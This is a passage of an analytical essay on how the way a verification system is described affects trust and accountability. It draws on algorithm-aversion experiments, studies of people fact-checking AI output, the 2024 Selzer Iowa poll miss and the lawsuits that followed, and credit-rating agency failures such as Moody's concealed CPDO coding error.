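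People may also judge a machine more harshly than a person for the same mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies with nearly 2,400 participants. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. Some saw a statistical model's forecasts for 15 past students alongside the students' real results, some made their own forecasts and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. They all then chose whether to base a cash bonus on the model's forecasts or their own. Those who had seen the model's forecasts and the results were less likely to choose the model, and their confidence in it averaged about 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

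The model was the better forecaster in all five studies. In the two that used airline passenger numbers, people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the studies, 83 per cent of participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model win, yet even they were generally less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. (In one study, this difference was not statistically significant.)

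Dietvorst and colleagues used a single description, telling the admissions officers that "thoughtful analysts" had put together a sophisticated model. The result therefore shows how people treat a well-recommended algorithm after it errs, but does not show whether they would have reacted less strongly if the description had been more modest.

Attribution is the least tested step. In a later analysis, Batteux and colleagues found that the cautious announcement kept people willing to be vaccinated partly because they retained more trust in the speaker and partly because they still thought the vaccine more effective. They also cite research on investment forecasts that turned out wrong. People had less trust in forecasters who had not acknowledged uncertainty, but they didn't pull out of the investment. If users of a checker behave similarly, a false promise could damage the company's reputation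 while people keep using the product.

According to a rival account, assimilation theory, people adjust what they perceive to match what they expected. Khadpe and colleagues found some support for this in how warm their metaphors made a bot seem, rather than how competent. People who expected a warm bot chatted with it longer and were more willing to cooperate with it. Assimilation may be common among users of oversight mechanisms, because expectations are hard to contradict when nobody can check the verdict.

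### The cost of modesty

A modest description makes people less willing to try a system in the first place. In a third study, Khadpe and colleagues showed 80 new people one of the original four metaphors and asked how likely they were to try the bot and keep using it. The high-competence metaphors averaged 2.95 out of 5 and the low-competence ones 1.5. People also expected to be more cooperative towards the bots described as competent, on a measure that included tolerating their errors. Few people would therefore have chosen to talk to the bot that users liked best after a conversation.

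An operator that earns money from new users therefore has a reason to promise a lot, even if it loses goodwill later. Khadpe and colleagues suggest starting with the impressive description and lowering expectations as soon as the conversation begins. That might suit a booking assistant, but the operator of a medical fact-checker would be attracting people with a claim it intends to withdraw.

Low expectations can also make people ignore good advice. In the first speed-dating experiment, people told that the model was 60 per cent accurate followed it less than those told 90 or 95 per cent, even though it was right about 80 per cent of the time for everybody. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) notes that people often avoid a superior algorithm once they learn that it is imperfect, and they learn this from a published error rate. The paper also found that people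 are more willing to use such an algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This remedy is hard to apply to an oversight mechanism, because users who could correct its verdicts would have less need of it.

In the vaccine experiments, by contrast, the uncertain versions did not significantly reduce initial trust. One explanation is that a range around a respectable figure still leads people to expect decent performance, whereas the word "toddler" leads them to expect very little. Public health decisions also differ from choosing an app. However, Batteux and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which very vague statements about a new vaccine reduced both trust and willingness to have it. An operator that wants to be candid without driving people away would probably do best to publish a specific number.

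### People checking current AI systems

Three studies from 2026 examine how people check AI output. None varied how the system was described, so they are only indirectly relevant to the older results.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. Participants could look up anything, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and little on the answer itself. Some people checked every answer and others checked none. A warm conversational style made people agree more often with wrong answers, which fits the earlier finding that manner affects trust separately from competence. If people decide whether to check before they have read the answer, a slogan that shapes their general opinion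 of a product may matter more than a warning next to one verdict.

AI can also mislead people when they use it to check information. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked participants to judge details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. The researchers had made about 30 per cent of them incorrect. Some participants worked from the full article, some from the three most relevant paragraphs and some from a language model's explanation of the answer. Both the paragraphs and the explanation saved time. People with the paragraphs judged about as well as those with the full article, but people with the explanation accepted more of the answers and caught fewer of the errors. Yazan and colleagues cite a similar result from 2024. People who used ChatGPT to check claims were faster than people who read Wikipedia passages and about as accurate overall,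 but they did worse when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong.

*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Thinh, Du and colleagues, 2026), the smallest of the three studies, observed 22 people using a set of tools to check statistics in an article. Their trust in the AI grew when several tools agreed and fell when its outputs were inconsistent. The drop in trust is sensible and broadly what the disconfirmation account predicts. Trusting the AI more when tools agree is riskier, because tools built on similar models can make correlated errors.

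These studies confirm that people often rely on AI when it is wrong, and that features unrelated to accuracy affect how much they rely on it. None of the three tested whether people forgive a current AI system more readily after a modest introduction, as they forgave the travel bot in 2020.

### The missing experiment

None of the experiments described here compared truth-finding wording with "game" or "statistical" wording for the same oversight tool. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Each participant would read one of four descriptions and then use the same fact-checker, which would give everyone the same verdicts on the same claims.

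| Group | Description |
|---|---|
| Truth | "This checker finds the truth." |
| Game | "Two AI models argue over each claim, and a third picks the winner." |
| Statistical | "This checker is wrong about once in every 20 claims." |
| Truth with error rate | "This checker aims to find the truth. It is wrong about once in every 20 claims." |

Participants would first say whether they wanted to use the checker or work alone, which measures first use. All of them would then judge 40 claims with its help, earning money for correct answers and paying a small fee whenever they opened the original source. Next, half of each group would learn that two of the 40 verdicts had been wrong, and the other half that eight had. Two errors are expected at an error rate of one in 20. At that rate, eight or more would occur less than once in 1,000 times, so they indicate a breakdown. Finally, they would all judge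 20 more claims and say what they thought had caused the errors.

Someone with calibrated trust would change little after two errors and a great deal after eight. If truth-finding wording does the harm its critics expect, the "truth" group will open few sources at first and abandon the checker after only two errors. If people treat a published error rate as an excuse for mistakes, the "statistical" group will change little even after eight. The "game" group is the hardest to predict, because its members are told that the checker can be wrong but not how often. Comparing the "truth" group with the "truth with error rate" group would show whether the slogan does any harm when the error rate appears beside it.

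The study would need a large sample because it tests whether one group loses more trust than another when there are eight errors instead of two. If the difference in lost trust were 0.34 standard deviations, the size that Batteux and colleagues found for trust, a standard calculation gives about 270 people in each of the eight conditions, or roughly 2,200 in all. The first speed-dating experiment had nearly that many participants.

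Four more groups could read the same descriptions but never learn about any errors, as is the case for most people who use a fact-checker. If the description "finds the truth" led them to open fewer sources, they would keep accepting false verdicts without knowing it, and they would seem satisfied to the operator.

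## Election polls and the inquiries that follow a miss

Publishing an error rate should work especially well for election polls, because pollsters state a margin of error, learn the real result within days, and hold an inquiry after bad years.

### What the margin of error covers

In late October 2024, J. Ann Selzer's polling company called randomly selected telephone numbers in Iowa for the *Des Moines Register*. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Iowa's *Order Granting Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025), the company interviewed 1,038 people and based the poll on the 808 who were likely voters. It then weighted their answers by age, sex and congressional district to match census data.

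Weighting gives more influence to groups that are underrepresented in the sample. If men are half the population but only 40 per cent of the sample, each man's answer counts 1.25 times and each woman's about 0.83 times. This works only if the men who answered think like the men who didn't.

The margin of error measures the error that comes from chance in random sampling. If a candidate has 50 per cent support, a random sample of 808 people has a standard error (the typical distance between the sample's figure and the population's) of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 808), or 1.76 percentage points. About 95 per cent of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the population's figure, which gives the margin that the *Register* published, plus or minus 3.4 points.

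A poll's margin of error covers only the error that comes from interviewing a sample instead of every voter. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main US body for pollsters, lists three other kinds of error in a court filing, *Brief of Amicus Curiae American Association for Public Opinion Research* (2026). Coverage error arises when the pollster's list omits some voters, as landline surveys omit many young people. Nonresponse error arises when those who answer differ from those who don't, and response rates can be as low as 1 or 2 per cent. Measurement error arises when people give wrong answers, for example by exaggerating how likely they are to vote. Election pollsters must also guess who will turn out, and some voters change their minds after the interview. Interviewing ten times as many people would cut the margin of error by about two-thirds but would not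 correct any of these other errors.

### How far polls really miss

AAPOR tells the court that the usual margin understates a poll's likely error. It cites a 2018 review in which Christopher Prosser and Jonathan Mellon found that errors had always been "substantially beyond that implied by stated margins of error". The table shows roughly how large errors have been in presidential polls from the last two weeks of each campaign. Its figures come from Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025), *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling*, AAPOR's inquiry into the 2024 election. The average miss is the average difference, in percentage points, between a poll's lead and the actual lead, ignoring direction. The lean is the same average with direction included, so misses on opposite sides cancel out.

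| Election | National polls: average miss | National polls: lean | State polls: average miss | State polls: lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3.9 | Republican 3.3 | 4.7 | Republican 1.7 |
| 2004 | 2.3 | Democratic 1.4 | 3.3 | Democratic 1.1 |
| 2008 | 2.2 | Republican 0.1 | 3.5 | Democratic 0.2 |
| 2012 | 3.1 | Republican 3.0 | 3.2 | Republican 1.9 |
| 2016 | 2.1 | Democratic 1.0 | 5.7 | Democratic 3.3 |
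| 2020 | 4.1 | Democratic 3.7 | 4.8 | Democratic 4.0 |
| 2024 | 2.6 | Democratic 2.5 | 3.0 | Democratic 2.6 |

Across the seven elections, state polls missed by an average of 4 points. If errors follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent of state polls came within 10 points of the real lead. If sampling were the only source of error, the same share of polls of 808 people would come within about 6.6 points. A reader who relied on the published margin would have expected polls to be about one and a half times as precise as they were.

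### What the inquiries found

AAPOR reviewed the polls after the 2016 and 2020 elections as well. The 2020 review found the largest national error in 40 years, according to a passage quoted in a subscriber's lawsuit against the *Register*. AAPOR also changed its advice on how to describe polls. Good Morning America's *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump* quotes AAPOR's warning that "polls are often misinterpreted as precise predictions" and that most aren't precise enough to call even a fairly close race.

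By 2024, many pollsters had also changed their methods, using people's 2020 votes to choose samples or weight answers. Pasek and colleagues judged 2024 a good year for polling. Across 611 polls for all offices, the average miss was 3.3 points, down from 5.3 in 2020 and 5.2 in 2016. State presidential polls were the most accurate since 1944.

The 2024 presidential election was the third in a row in which polls underestimated Republicans. The size of the misses looks ordinary. If each national poll had interviewed 1,000 people and sampling were the only source of error, the average miss would have been about 2.5 points, and the actual figure was 2.6. The shared direction is much harder to put down to chance, because random sampling errors should largely cancel out. The 60 national polls came from 36 firms, and with just one poll from each, the average lean would normally be within about a point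 of zero. It was 2.5 points. Each poll's miss could plausibly be an expected error, but the whole set shows a breakdown that anyone checking polls one at a time against their margins of error would not have noticed.

Pasek and colleagues traced part of the lean to groups that polls had measured badly. In Republican areas, polls reached too few Republicans compared with Democrats. They also overstated Hispanic support for Democrats and underestimated how many people who hadn't voted in 2020 would vote this time. Turnout rose in counties that had backed Donald Trump in 2020 and fell in those that had leaned towards Joe Biden, but most pollsters had assumed that voters would be distributed much as before. This explains "a moderate share" of the remaining lean.

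Better weighting reduced the error but did not eliminate it. In 48 sets of raw data that recorded respondents' 2020 votes, the unweighted answers overstated Democrats by an average of 9.9 points. Weighting by demographics cut this to 5.1, and the pollsters' own weights cut it to 4.3. Weighting by past vote risks making a sample resemble the last electorate when the next one may differ.

The inquiry did not settle the main question of whether the problem will end once Trump is no longer on the ballot. He was on it in all three elections, and polls for the 2018 and 2022 midterms leaned by less than a point, so it may, but Pasek and colleagues say this is unclear.

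The task force also tested for herding, in which pollsters nudge their results towards other firms' numbers. If a firm is copying, its results should be closer to polls published in the week before its own than to those published in the week after. Only one firm showed that pattern. The polls probably agreed because pollsters now use similar methods. The task force warns that this can amplify shared blind spots, which would produce correlated errors.

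AAPOR's inquiries are not fully independent. The 16 members of the 2024 task force included pollsters and journalists from organisations that publish polls. The task force asked 86 of the busiest polling organisations for data, and 24 supplied raw files. Still, the members published a finding that embarrasses their profession, and an election result is hard to dispute. Few operators of newer oversight mechanisms face an inquiry of this kind.

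### Why chance can't explain the Iowa poll

Selzer had run the *Register*'s Iowa Poll since 1987 and had an outstanding reputation. Three days before the 2024 election, the newspaper published her final result, which put Kamala Harris ahead of Trump by 47 per cent to 44. Trump won the state by 13 points, so the poll missed the margin by 16 points.

To see whether chance could have done this, count each Harris supporter as +1, each Trump supporter as −1 and everyone else as 0. The average is Harris's lead, 0.03. The variance of one answer is 0.47 + 0.44 − 0.03², or 0.909, and the standard error of the lead is therefore

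√(0.909 ÷ 808) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4 points.

This happens to equal the published margin of error for a single candidate's share. In a close race, the lead is about twice as uncertain as either share, because a voter wrongly assigned to Harris is usually also missing from Trump's total. The lead's margin of error is 1.96 times as large, or 6.6 points, so even with no other source of error, the poll was compatible with anything from a 4-point Trump lead to a 10-point Harris lead.

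A miss of 16 points is 4.8 standard errors, which chance would produce about once in half a million polls. Weighting usually makes a poll less precise than this calculation assumes, but a 16-point miss would fall within the 95 per cent range only if weighting had made the 808 interviews no more precise than about 136 unweighted ones.

Selzer's poll was probably already wrong when she took it. Pollsters often defend a miss by saying that a poll is a snapshot, not a forecast, and it's true that voters can change their minds. But the poll was less than two weeks old at the election, and 9 per cent of respondents had named neither candidate. If all of them had voted for Trump, he would have won by 6 points. He won by 13. *Petition* (Trump, 2024), which began his lawsuit over the poll, lists four other Iowa polls taken at almost the same time, in the first three days of November, that put him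 ahead by 7 to 9 points.

The most likely cause is a sample with too many Democrats. *Petition* (Donnelly, 2025), which began the subscriber's case, compares the poll with results in Iowa's four congressional districts. The poll overstated the Democratic side in all four, by between 11 and 28 points. The petition also cites PollFair, an online analyst that reweighted Selzer's data using exit polls from past elections. Selzer's sample leaned Republican by 2 points and PollFair's version by 10, which turned Harris's 3-point lead into a 6-point lead for Trump. One weighting decision could therefore account for 9 points of the poll's 16-point error, and the other 7 are roughly at the limit of what chance could explain.

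FIRE's *Donnelly v. Des Moines Register* recounts that Selzer called the poll the "biggest miss of my career", released detailed results with weighted and unweighted answers, and published her theories about the cause, inviting others to add theirs. She did not use the margin of error as an excuse. Although FIRE, a free-speech organisation, represents her without charge and has an interest in showing her at her best, the conduct it describes is close to good incident response.

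### The subscriber's lawsuit

Dennis Donnelly sued Selzer, the *Register* and its owner, Gannett, in January 2025 on behalf of all the newspaper's subscribers. His claims included fraud and professional malpractice. He compared the poll to a defective oven, a product that did not do what the seller promised.

Donnelly's best evidence was the *Register*'s own explanation of the margin of error. He quotes the newspaper as telling readers that if it repeated the survey, the findings "would not vary from the true population value" by more than 3.4 points 19 times out of 20. That would be true only if sampling were the only source of error. In a 2021 article, the *Register* had asked whether a margin of error meant that the data wasn't accurate, and answered no, because "The Iowa Poll is carefully constructed to ensure that it is accurate". The newspaper had turned a limited statement about sampling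 into a promise about truth. It made the same promise in 2024, after AAPOR had urged pollsters to emphasise uncertainty.

Donnelly went much further, arguing that a 16-point miss must be either fraud or recklessness. He cited a claim that an honest poll would miss by that much only once in 3.5 million times. That figure rules out bad luck but not an honest mistake in sampling or weighting. Past polls imply very different odds. If state polls normally miss by an average of 4 points, a 16-point miss should happen about once in 650 polls. Pollsters released 291 state presidential polls in the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign. With that many polls each election, a miss this large would occur somewhere in the country about once every two elections.

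Judge Rebecca Ebinger of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Iowa dismissed the case in November 2025. She held that the First Amendment required Donnelly to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendants knew the poll was false or seriously doubted it. Ebinger accepted that the odds of an error of five standard deviations are one in 3.5 million, but not that those odds applied to this poll, because they assume a truly representative sample. (A footnote appears to treat the figure as covering errors in both directions, but it covers only one.) Donnelly had not alleged that Selzer altered answers or departed from her published method. He also had not explained why she would sacrifice a reputation built over decades.

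The claims also failed under Iowa law. Reason's *This Ruling Does Not Bode Well for Trump's Attempt to Portray Journalism* (2025) quotes Ebinger's view that a newspaper, unlike an accountant, does not supply information to a limited group of clients. On the consumer fraud claim, she noted that the results matched the methodology published with them. Describing the procedure protects an operator in this way even when the procedure is poor.

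Donnelly appealed to the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The case was pending in April 2026, when the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) filed a brief supporting the newspaper. AAPOR also filed a brief supporting the newspaper, in which it argued that unusual results are inevitable and sometimes right. For example, only one firm foresaw Zohran Mamdani's success in New York's 2025 mayoral primary, because it expected many more young voters. AAPOR also fears that pollsters facing lawsuits would stop publishing surprising results or adjust them towards the average, making polls less informative.

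The second argument is stronger than the first. AAPOR quotes the forecaster Nate Silver, who notes that 1 in 20 polls should fall outside the margin of error by chance, but chance cannot explain the Iowa poll's miss of 4.8 standard errors. The other errors AAPOR lists can explain it, and they are enough for its legal case. The brief presents the poll mainly as an outlier, which makes a probable fault in the sample sound like bad luck.

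### Trump's lawsuit

Trump sued the same defendants in December 2024, alleging that Selzer had manipulated the poll to help Harris. He filed a new version in an Iowa state court on 30 June 2025, one day before a state law took effect that speeds up the dismissal of lawsuits over public debate (Belin, 2026, *Why Trump's lawsuit against Selzer, Des Moines Register failed on every level*). After a dispute over whether the case belonged in federal court, it continued in the state court.

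Trump's lawyers argued that the poll was commercial speech, which US law protects less strongly than political speech. Judge Scott Beattie rejected this on 23 September 2026. He said that if a newspaper's profit motive made its speech commercial, the government could regulate even its editorials, as The Free Speech Center's *Trump v. Selzer et al (Iowa District Court for Polk County, 2026)* (2026) explains. He added that "A poll is simply an estimate" and that a conjecture about the future cannot be proved false, even if the speaker knew better. The defendants also had not used the poll to obtain money from the plaintiffs, as fraud would require.

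In *Iowa judge dismisses Trump's lawsuit against Des Moines Register and pollster*, Hannah Fingerhut of the Associated Press (2026) reports that the judge, Beattie, would have dismissed the case even if the pollster, Selzer, had fabricated the results. A spokesman for Trump's lawyers said the president would take the case to the Iowa Supreme Court.

Beattie's reasoning limits what other operators can learn from the case. A fabricated poll is not a statistical estimate, so Selzer's protection depended more on her subject, an election, than on her margin of error. An operator that sells verdicts on drug doses could publish an equally careful error rate and still not get the same protection.

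The judges and pollsters also disagree about what a poll is. Beattie treated it as a conjecture about the future. FIRE's *VICTORY! Federal district court dismisses class-action suit against pollster J. Ann Selzer* (2025) quotes Ebinger's description of polls as "a mere snapshot of a dynamic and changing electorate", which is closer to AAPOR's position that polls are estimates, not forecasts. The election result is the ground truth for a forecast, but a pollster can always say that opinion changed after a snapshot. Both descriptions are defensible, but an operator who switches between them after a miss can avoid being wrong under either.

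### When a margin of error becomes an excuse

Polling gives mixed support to the idea that publishing an error rate improves the response to failure. Pollsters measure their misses and publish the results, and Selzer released her data within weeks of a humiliating error. They could do this partly because nobody had expected perfection. But they were also pushed towards openness by concern for their reputations, professional rules, and election results that would have exposed their errors anyway.

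The same description can excuse systematic bias, especially when the published margin of error covers only the error that is easiest to calculate. A pollster whose results are 3 points too favourable to Democrats in election after election can truthfully say each time that they were within the margin. AAPOR requires members of its Transparency Initiative to acknowledge error that they can't measure. This is better than silence, but a general disclaimer gives readers no idea how large that error might be.

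The lawsuits may encourage more disclaimers. In *The Assessment and Impact of Donald Trump's Lawsuit Against Ann Selzer*, Pardau, writing as AAPOR's outside lawyer, advises pollsters to make disclaimers more prominent, review their methods and ask clients to cover the cost of legal claims. Only the review would make a poll more accurate. Disclaimers would be more useful if they gave the record of similar polls. The *Register* could have told its readers that state polls since 2000 had missed the lead by more than 4 points on average, and that Republicans had done better than the polls suggested in the last two presidential elections.

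## Credit ratings, objective in marketing and opinion in court

Credit rating agencies promised investors objective and independent assessments in their marketing. When investors lost money and sued, the agencies argued that ratings were only opinions, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) added that nobody should have relied on its promises of objectivity. Unlike polls, ratings can take years to prove wrong.

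### How agencies make a rating, and who pays

A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The top grade is AAA at S&P and Aaa at Moody's. On S&P's scale, ratings in the BBB range or above are investment grade, and lower ratings are junk. Each step on the scale is called a notch.

Analysts study the debt, often with a computer model, and a committee decides on the grade. Other staff monitor the debt afterwards and propose changing the grade if the debt becomes riskier. The issuer, who sells the debt, usually pays for the rating, although investors are the ones who need to know whether the debt is safe. An agency with strict standards can therefore lose business to a more generous rival.

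The failures of 2007 and 2008 mostly involved two products. A residential mortgage-backed security (RMBS) pays investors from the repayments on a large pool of home loans. Its layers, or tranches, absorb losses in a fixed order, so the top one can be safe even if some borrowers stop paying. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) does the same with other debts, which may be tranches of RMBS.

A credit rating can be based on a specific default rate. To rate some ten-year notes AAA, S&P required a default rate below 0.728 per cent in its simulations, according to Justice Jagot, the trial judge in a later Australian lawsuit over the notes (*Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)*, 2012). Of 1,000 notes at that threshold, about 7 should default. If the defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be 2.7, and 16 defaults would be enough to suggest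 that the rating method had failed. But debts that depend on the same housing market tend to default together. With a correlation of only 0.05 between every pair of notes, the standard deviation would be about 19. An agency can then blame a housing crash for almost any number of defaults, unless it has said beforehand how bad a crash AAA notes should survive.

Official rules made ratings matter whether or not they were accurate. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, recognised certain agencies as "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". Its most important criterion, quoted in an order by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2012), was that the main users of ratings already considered the agency credible and reliable. Other rules required investors to hold debts with an AAA or investment-grade rating.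 An issuer that needs an AAA rating to reach these investors will want one even if nobody trusts the agency's judgement. Senate investigators concluded in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that such rules added to the pressure for inflated ratings.

The same rules can force investors to sell after a downgrade, and so can private investment policies. When S&P cut the Australian notes from AAA to BBB+, which was still investment grade, Local Government Financial Services (LGFS) could no longer keep them under its own policy. It sold them to its parent company and lost nearly A$16 million.

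### The mortgage ratings that failed

Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS) and $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. The commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, called Moody's "a Triple-A factory". According to his figures, quoted in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*, Moody's gave its top grade to 42,625 RMBS over those eight years, including 9,029 in 2006, or about 35 every working day.

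Starting in July 2007, Moody's and S&P cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on RMBS and CDOs to junk, according to the Senate investigators' report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or issued warnings on more than 6,300 RMBS and 1,900 CDOs.

S&P responded to the Senate's findings by saying that, like many others, it had not foreseen "the speed and extent of the housing downturn", according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*. That may be true of some early ratings, but it does not fit events inside S&P from late 2006, which the company acknowledged in a statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*.

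In November 2006, the head of the group that monitored S&P's mortgage ratings sent colleagues a spreadsheet named "Subprime_Trouble.XLS". In more than half of the subprime deals that S&P had rated that year, seriously overdue loans equalled at least a quarter of the cushion protecting the lowest-rated tranche. The group's minutes for January 2007 mention a housing bubble. In February, the group's staff proposed public warnings on tranches from about 30 deals, and a committee that included people who rated new deals approved warnings for 11. In July, S&P issued warnings on 612 tranches. Until then, it continued to rate CDOs backed largely by subprime RMBS without adjusting its criteria for the downgrades its analysts expected.

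### The coding error at Moody's

Moody's found a simpler fault in a smaller product, the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO). A CPDO earns money by selling insurance against corporate defaults. When it loses money, it insures more debt, up to a limit, to win the money back. ABN Amro, the bank that invented it, compared this to a gambler doubling the bet after each loss.

The SEC (2010) report on its investigation gives the fullest account of the error. Moody's had no model for CPDOs, so it built one in 2006 and awarded its first Aaa that September. By the end of the year it had rated notes from twelve CPDO issuers. In January 2007, an investment bank's model produced different results, and an analyst in New York who was asked to find out why discovered a coding error in the Moody's model. The error had raised the results by 1.5 to 3.5 notches for eleven of the twelve issuers, whose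 notes had a face value of just under $1 billion. Aa3, three notches below Aaa, is still a high grade, but investors had bought notes that Moody's had rated as safe as any debt can be.

A committee of senior staff met several times in France and Britain to decide what to do. On 24 January, one member emailed the chairman about "an important reputation risk issue". The member was inclined to keep the effect on ratings small by choosing more favourable assumptions, rather than allow "the possibility of a hint that the model has a bug".

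Moody's corrected the code on 12 February but did not change the ratings. On 27 April, the committee voted against downgrading the notes. Most were performing well, so Moody's could not have explained a downgrade without announcing the error. The SEC found that the committee also considered three things unrelated to credit risk: a downgrade could hurt Moody's reputation while European media were already criticising another of its methods, it could affect investors who had relied on the original ratings, and it would seem to confirm a competitor's criticism of Moody's CPDO ratings.

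Moody's own rules prohibited this. In its principles for rating committees, Moody's promised that it would "not forbear or refrain from taking a rating action" because of the effect on itself or anyone else. Two months after the vote, Moody's applied for official registration and included those principles among its procedures. The executive who certified the application did not know what the committee had done.

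The committee began downgrading the notes in January 2008, citing market conditions that had arisen since its vote, without mentioning the error. The *Financial Times* revealed the error on 20 May. Moody's started an internal investigation when the newspaper's reporters called, and admitted on 1 July that some committee members had considered inappropriate factors. It dismissed three managers.

Moody's corrected its error quietly and later blamed individuals, as one would expect of an operator that has promised truth, although the managers deserved some of the blame. Moody's had made that promise in its 2005 annual report, where it wrote of reinforcing "a sense of trust in the accuracy, independence, and reliability" of its products. Shareholders later used the passage against the company, according to an order by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2013).

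The match is weaker than it looks, because a published error rate would not have excused a coding error, and a company with humbler advertising might also have hidden a billion-dollar bug. But the email suggests that the committee feared the downgrades less than any admission that the model could fail. If Moody's had regularly reported faults in its models, one more would have been less of a threat. The concern about investors who had relied on the ratings also supports the match, because a correction does more damage when more people trust the rating.

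### Reputation or revenue

The agencies' financial incentives are the obvious rival explanation. The combined annual revenue of the three largest agencies rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, and most of the increase came from complex products, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Angelides said that Moody's revenue from such products had grown by 523 per cent since 1998. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* argues that accurate ratings would have put investors off, slowed the sale of new securities and cut the agencies' profits.

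At S&P, the commercial motive is documented. In 2004, while S&P was updating its CDO model, the head of its CDO group wanted investment-grade deals to score two to three notches higher so that the company would gain market share. He resisted a senior analyst's proposed changes that he thought would lose business, and he said another manager did the same. In July 2005, an investment bank complained that the new version would lose S&P its advantage on some deals, and a manager then reported that the launch had been "toned down and slowed down". The head of mortgage monitoring regularly complained, according to several colleagues, that executives blocked downgrades to protect the ratings business.

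All of this could have happened without a public promise of objectivity. Revenue explains why S&P's initial grades were too high better than the promise does. The promise matters more afterwards, because an agency that has marketed itself as objective cannot admit that market share influenced its model. At Moody's, the SEC's list of improper reasons includes reputation but not fees, but the two are hard to separate because issuers pay for a rating agency's reputation. A better test of the promise's effect would need an agency that makes the same promise but is paid by investors, or an issuer-paid agency that promises less.

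### Opinion and puffery in American courts

Investors paid indirectly for S&P's ratings, yet S&P told them not to rely on the ratings when making investment decisions. Its disclaimer, quoted in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, described the ratings as "solely statements of opinion and not statements of fact".

The disclaimer supported one of two defences, the opinion defence, which concerns the rating itself. If a rating is an opinion, even a badly wrong one is fraud only if the agency did not genuinely believe it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *November 2013 Securities Litigation Update* (2013) explains that agencies had successfully used this argument, along with the constitutional right to free speech, against private investors. Fact-checkers have defended their labels in a similar way. The agencies' defence had limits even then. In May 2012, a New York judge held that investors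 could sue over ratings for negligent misrepresentation, which does not require dishonesty. The agencies challenged the decision in a *Motion for Reconsideration* (2012).

The puffery defence concerns the advertising around the rating. In US law, a false statement counts as securities fraud only if it is material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A boast such as "we set the standard for best practices" is too vague to pass this test, so the company may owe nothing even if it knew the boast was untrue.

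The puffery defence worked in 2012 against a pension fund that had bought shares in McGraw-Hill, S&P's parent company. The fund argued that executives had kept the share price too high by praising S&P's integrity while knowing that its methods were a sham. It did not challenge any particular rating. In *Boca Raton Firefighters & Police Pension Fund v. Bahash*, a federal appeals court held that this praise was puffery. The praise included an executive's statement on a conference call that S&P's new code of practice "underscores our own dedication" to transparent and independent decisions, and a reference on another call to S&P's "integrity, reliability and credibility".

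The fund argued that these remarks were about the ratings business specifically, not the company's general character. The judges answered that vagueness makes a statement puffery, whatever its subject. They also found that the 280-page complaint did not properly explain why each statement was false or show that executives meant to deceive, so the fund would have lost even if it had quoted more specific statements. The Supreme Court declined to revive the case, DS News reported.

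When the Justice Department sued S&P in February 2013, seeking as much as $5 billion, the company tried the same defence. Judge David Carter, in California, called it "deeply and unavoidably troubling". Legal Newsline's *Federal judge gives DOJ's lawsuit against S&P the green light* quotes his summary of S&P's position, which was that investors, issuers, regulators and legislators should have relied on "not one" of its public statements about objective ratings. Carter refused to dismiss the case.

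The two courts considered different statements, because the pension fund relied largely on an executive's compliment to S&P's code, while the Justice Department relied on the code itself. S&P had written that its fee from an issuer "must not be a factor" in the analysis, and that business relationships "shall not" affect ratings. Carter held that these "shalls" and "must nots" were specific claims about current policy, not "aspirational musings". A court can check such claims against emails and minutes, but it cannot check a claim of "integrity" in the same way.

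The audiences also differed: buyers of McGraw-Hill shares want to know how much the company will earn and may reasonably ignore an executive's compliments, while buyers of a CDO want to know whether its AAA rating is honest. At the hearing, S&P argued that no reasonable investor could have relied on its claims of objectivity. According to the law firm Orrick, Carter answered that this argument would raise the question of whether S&P itself believed its ratings had any value in predicting who would repay.

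S&P also argued that it could not have schemed to take money from investors, because issuers paid its fees. Carter rejected this too, because S&P knew that issuers routinely passed the cost on to investors.

He ruled early in the case, when a judge assumes the allegations are true, so he decided only that the government could try to prove them. Still, the ruling makes the vaguest promises the safest, though they may be the most persuasive, and an operator takes on more legal risk by writing down a definite rule, which is the opposite of what one might expect. The Iowa pollster's published methodology helped defeat a consumer fraud claim, but nobody showed that she had departed from it, whereas the government alleged that S&P had broken its own rules.

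### The settlement of 2015

S&P and the government never went to trial. In February 2015, S&P and its parent, by then called McGraw Hill Financial, agreed to pay $1.375 billion, half to the federal government as a penalty and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia. S&P also withdrew its allegation that the government had sued in revenge for its 2011 downgrade of US government debt.

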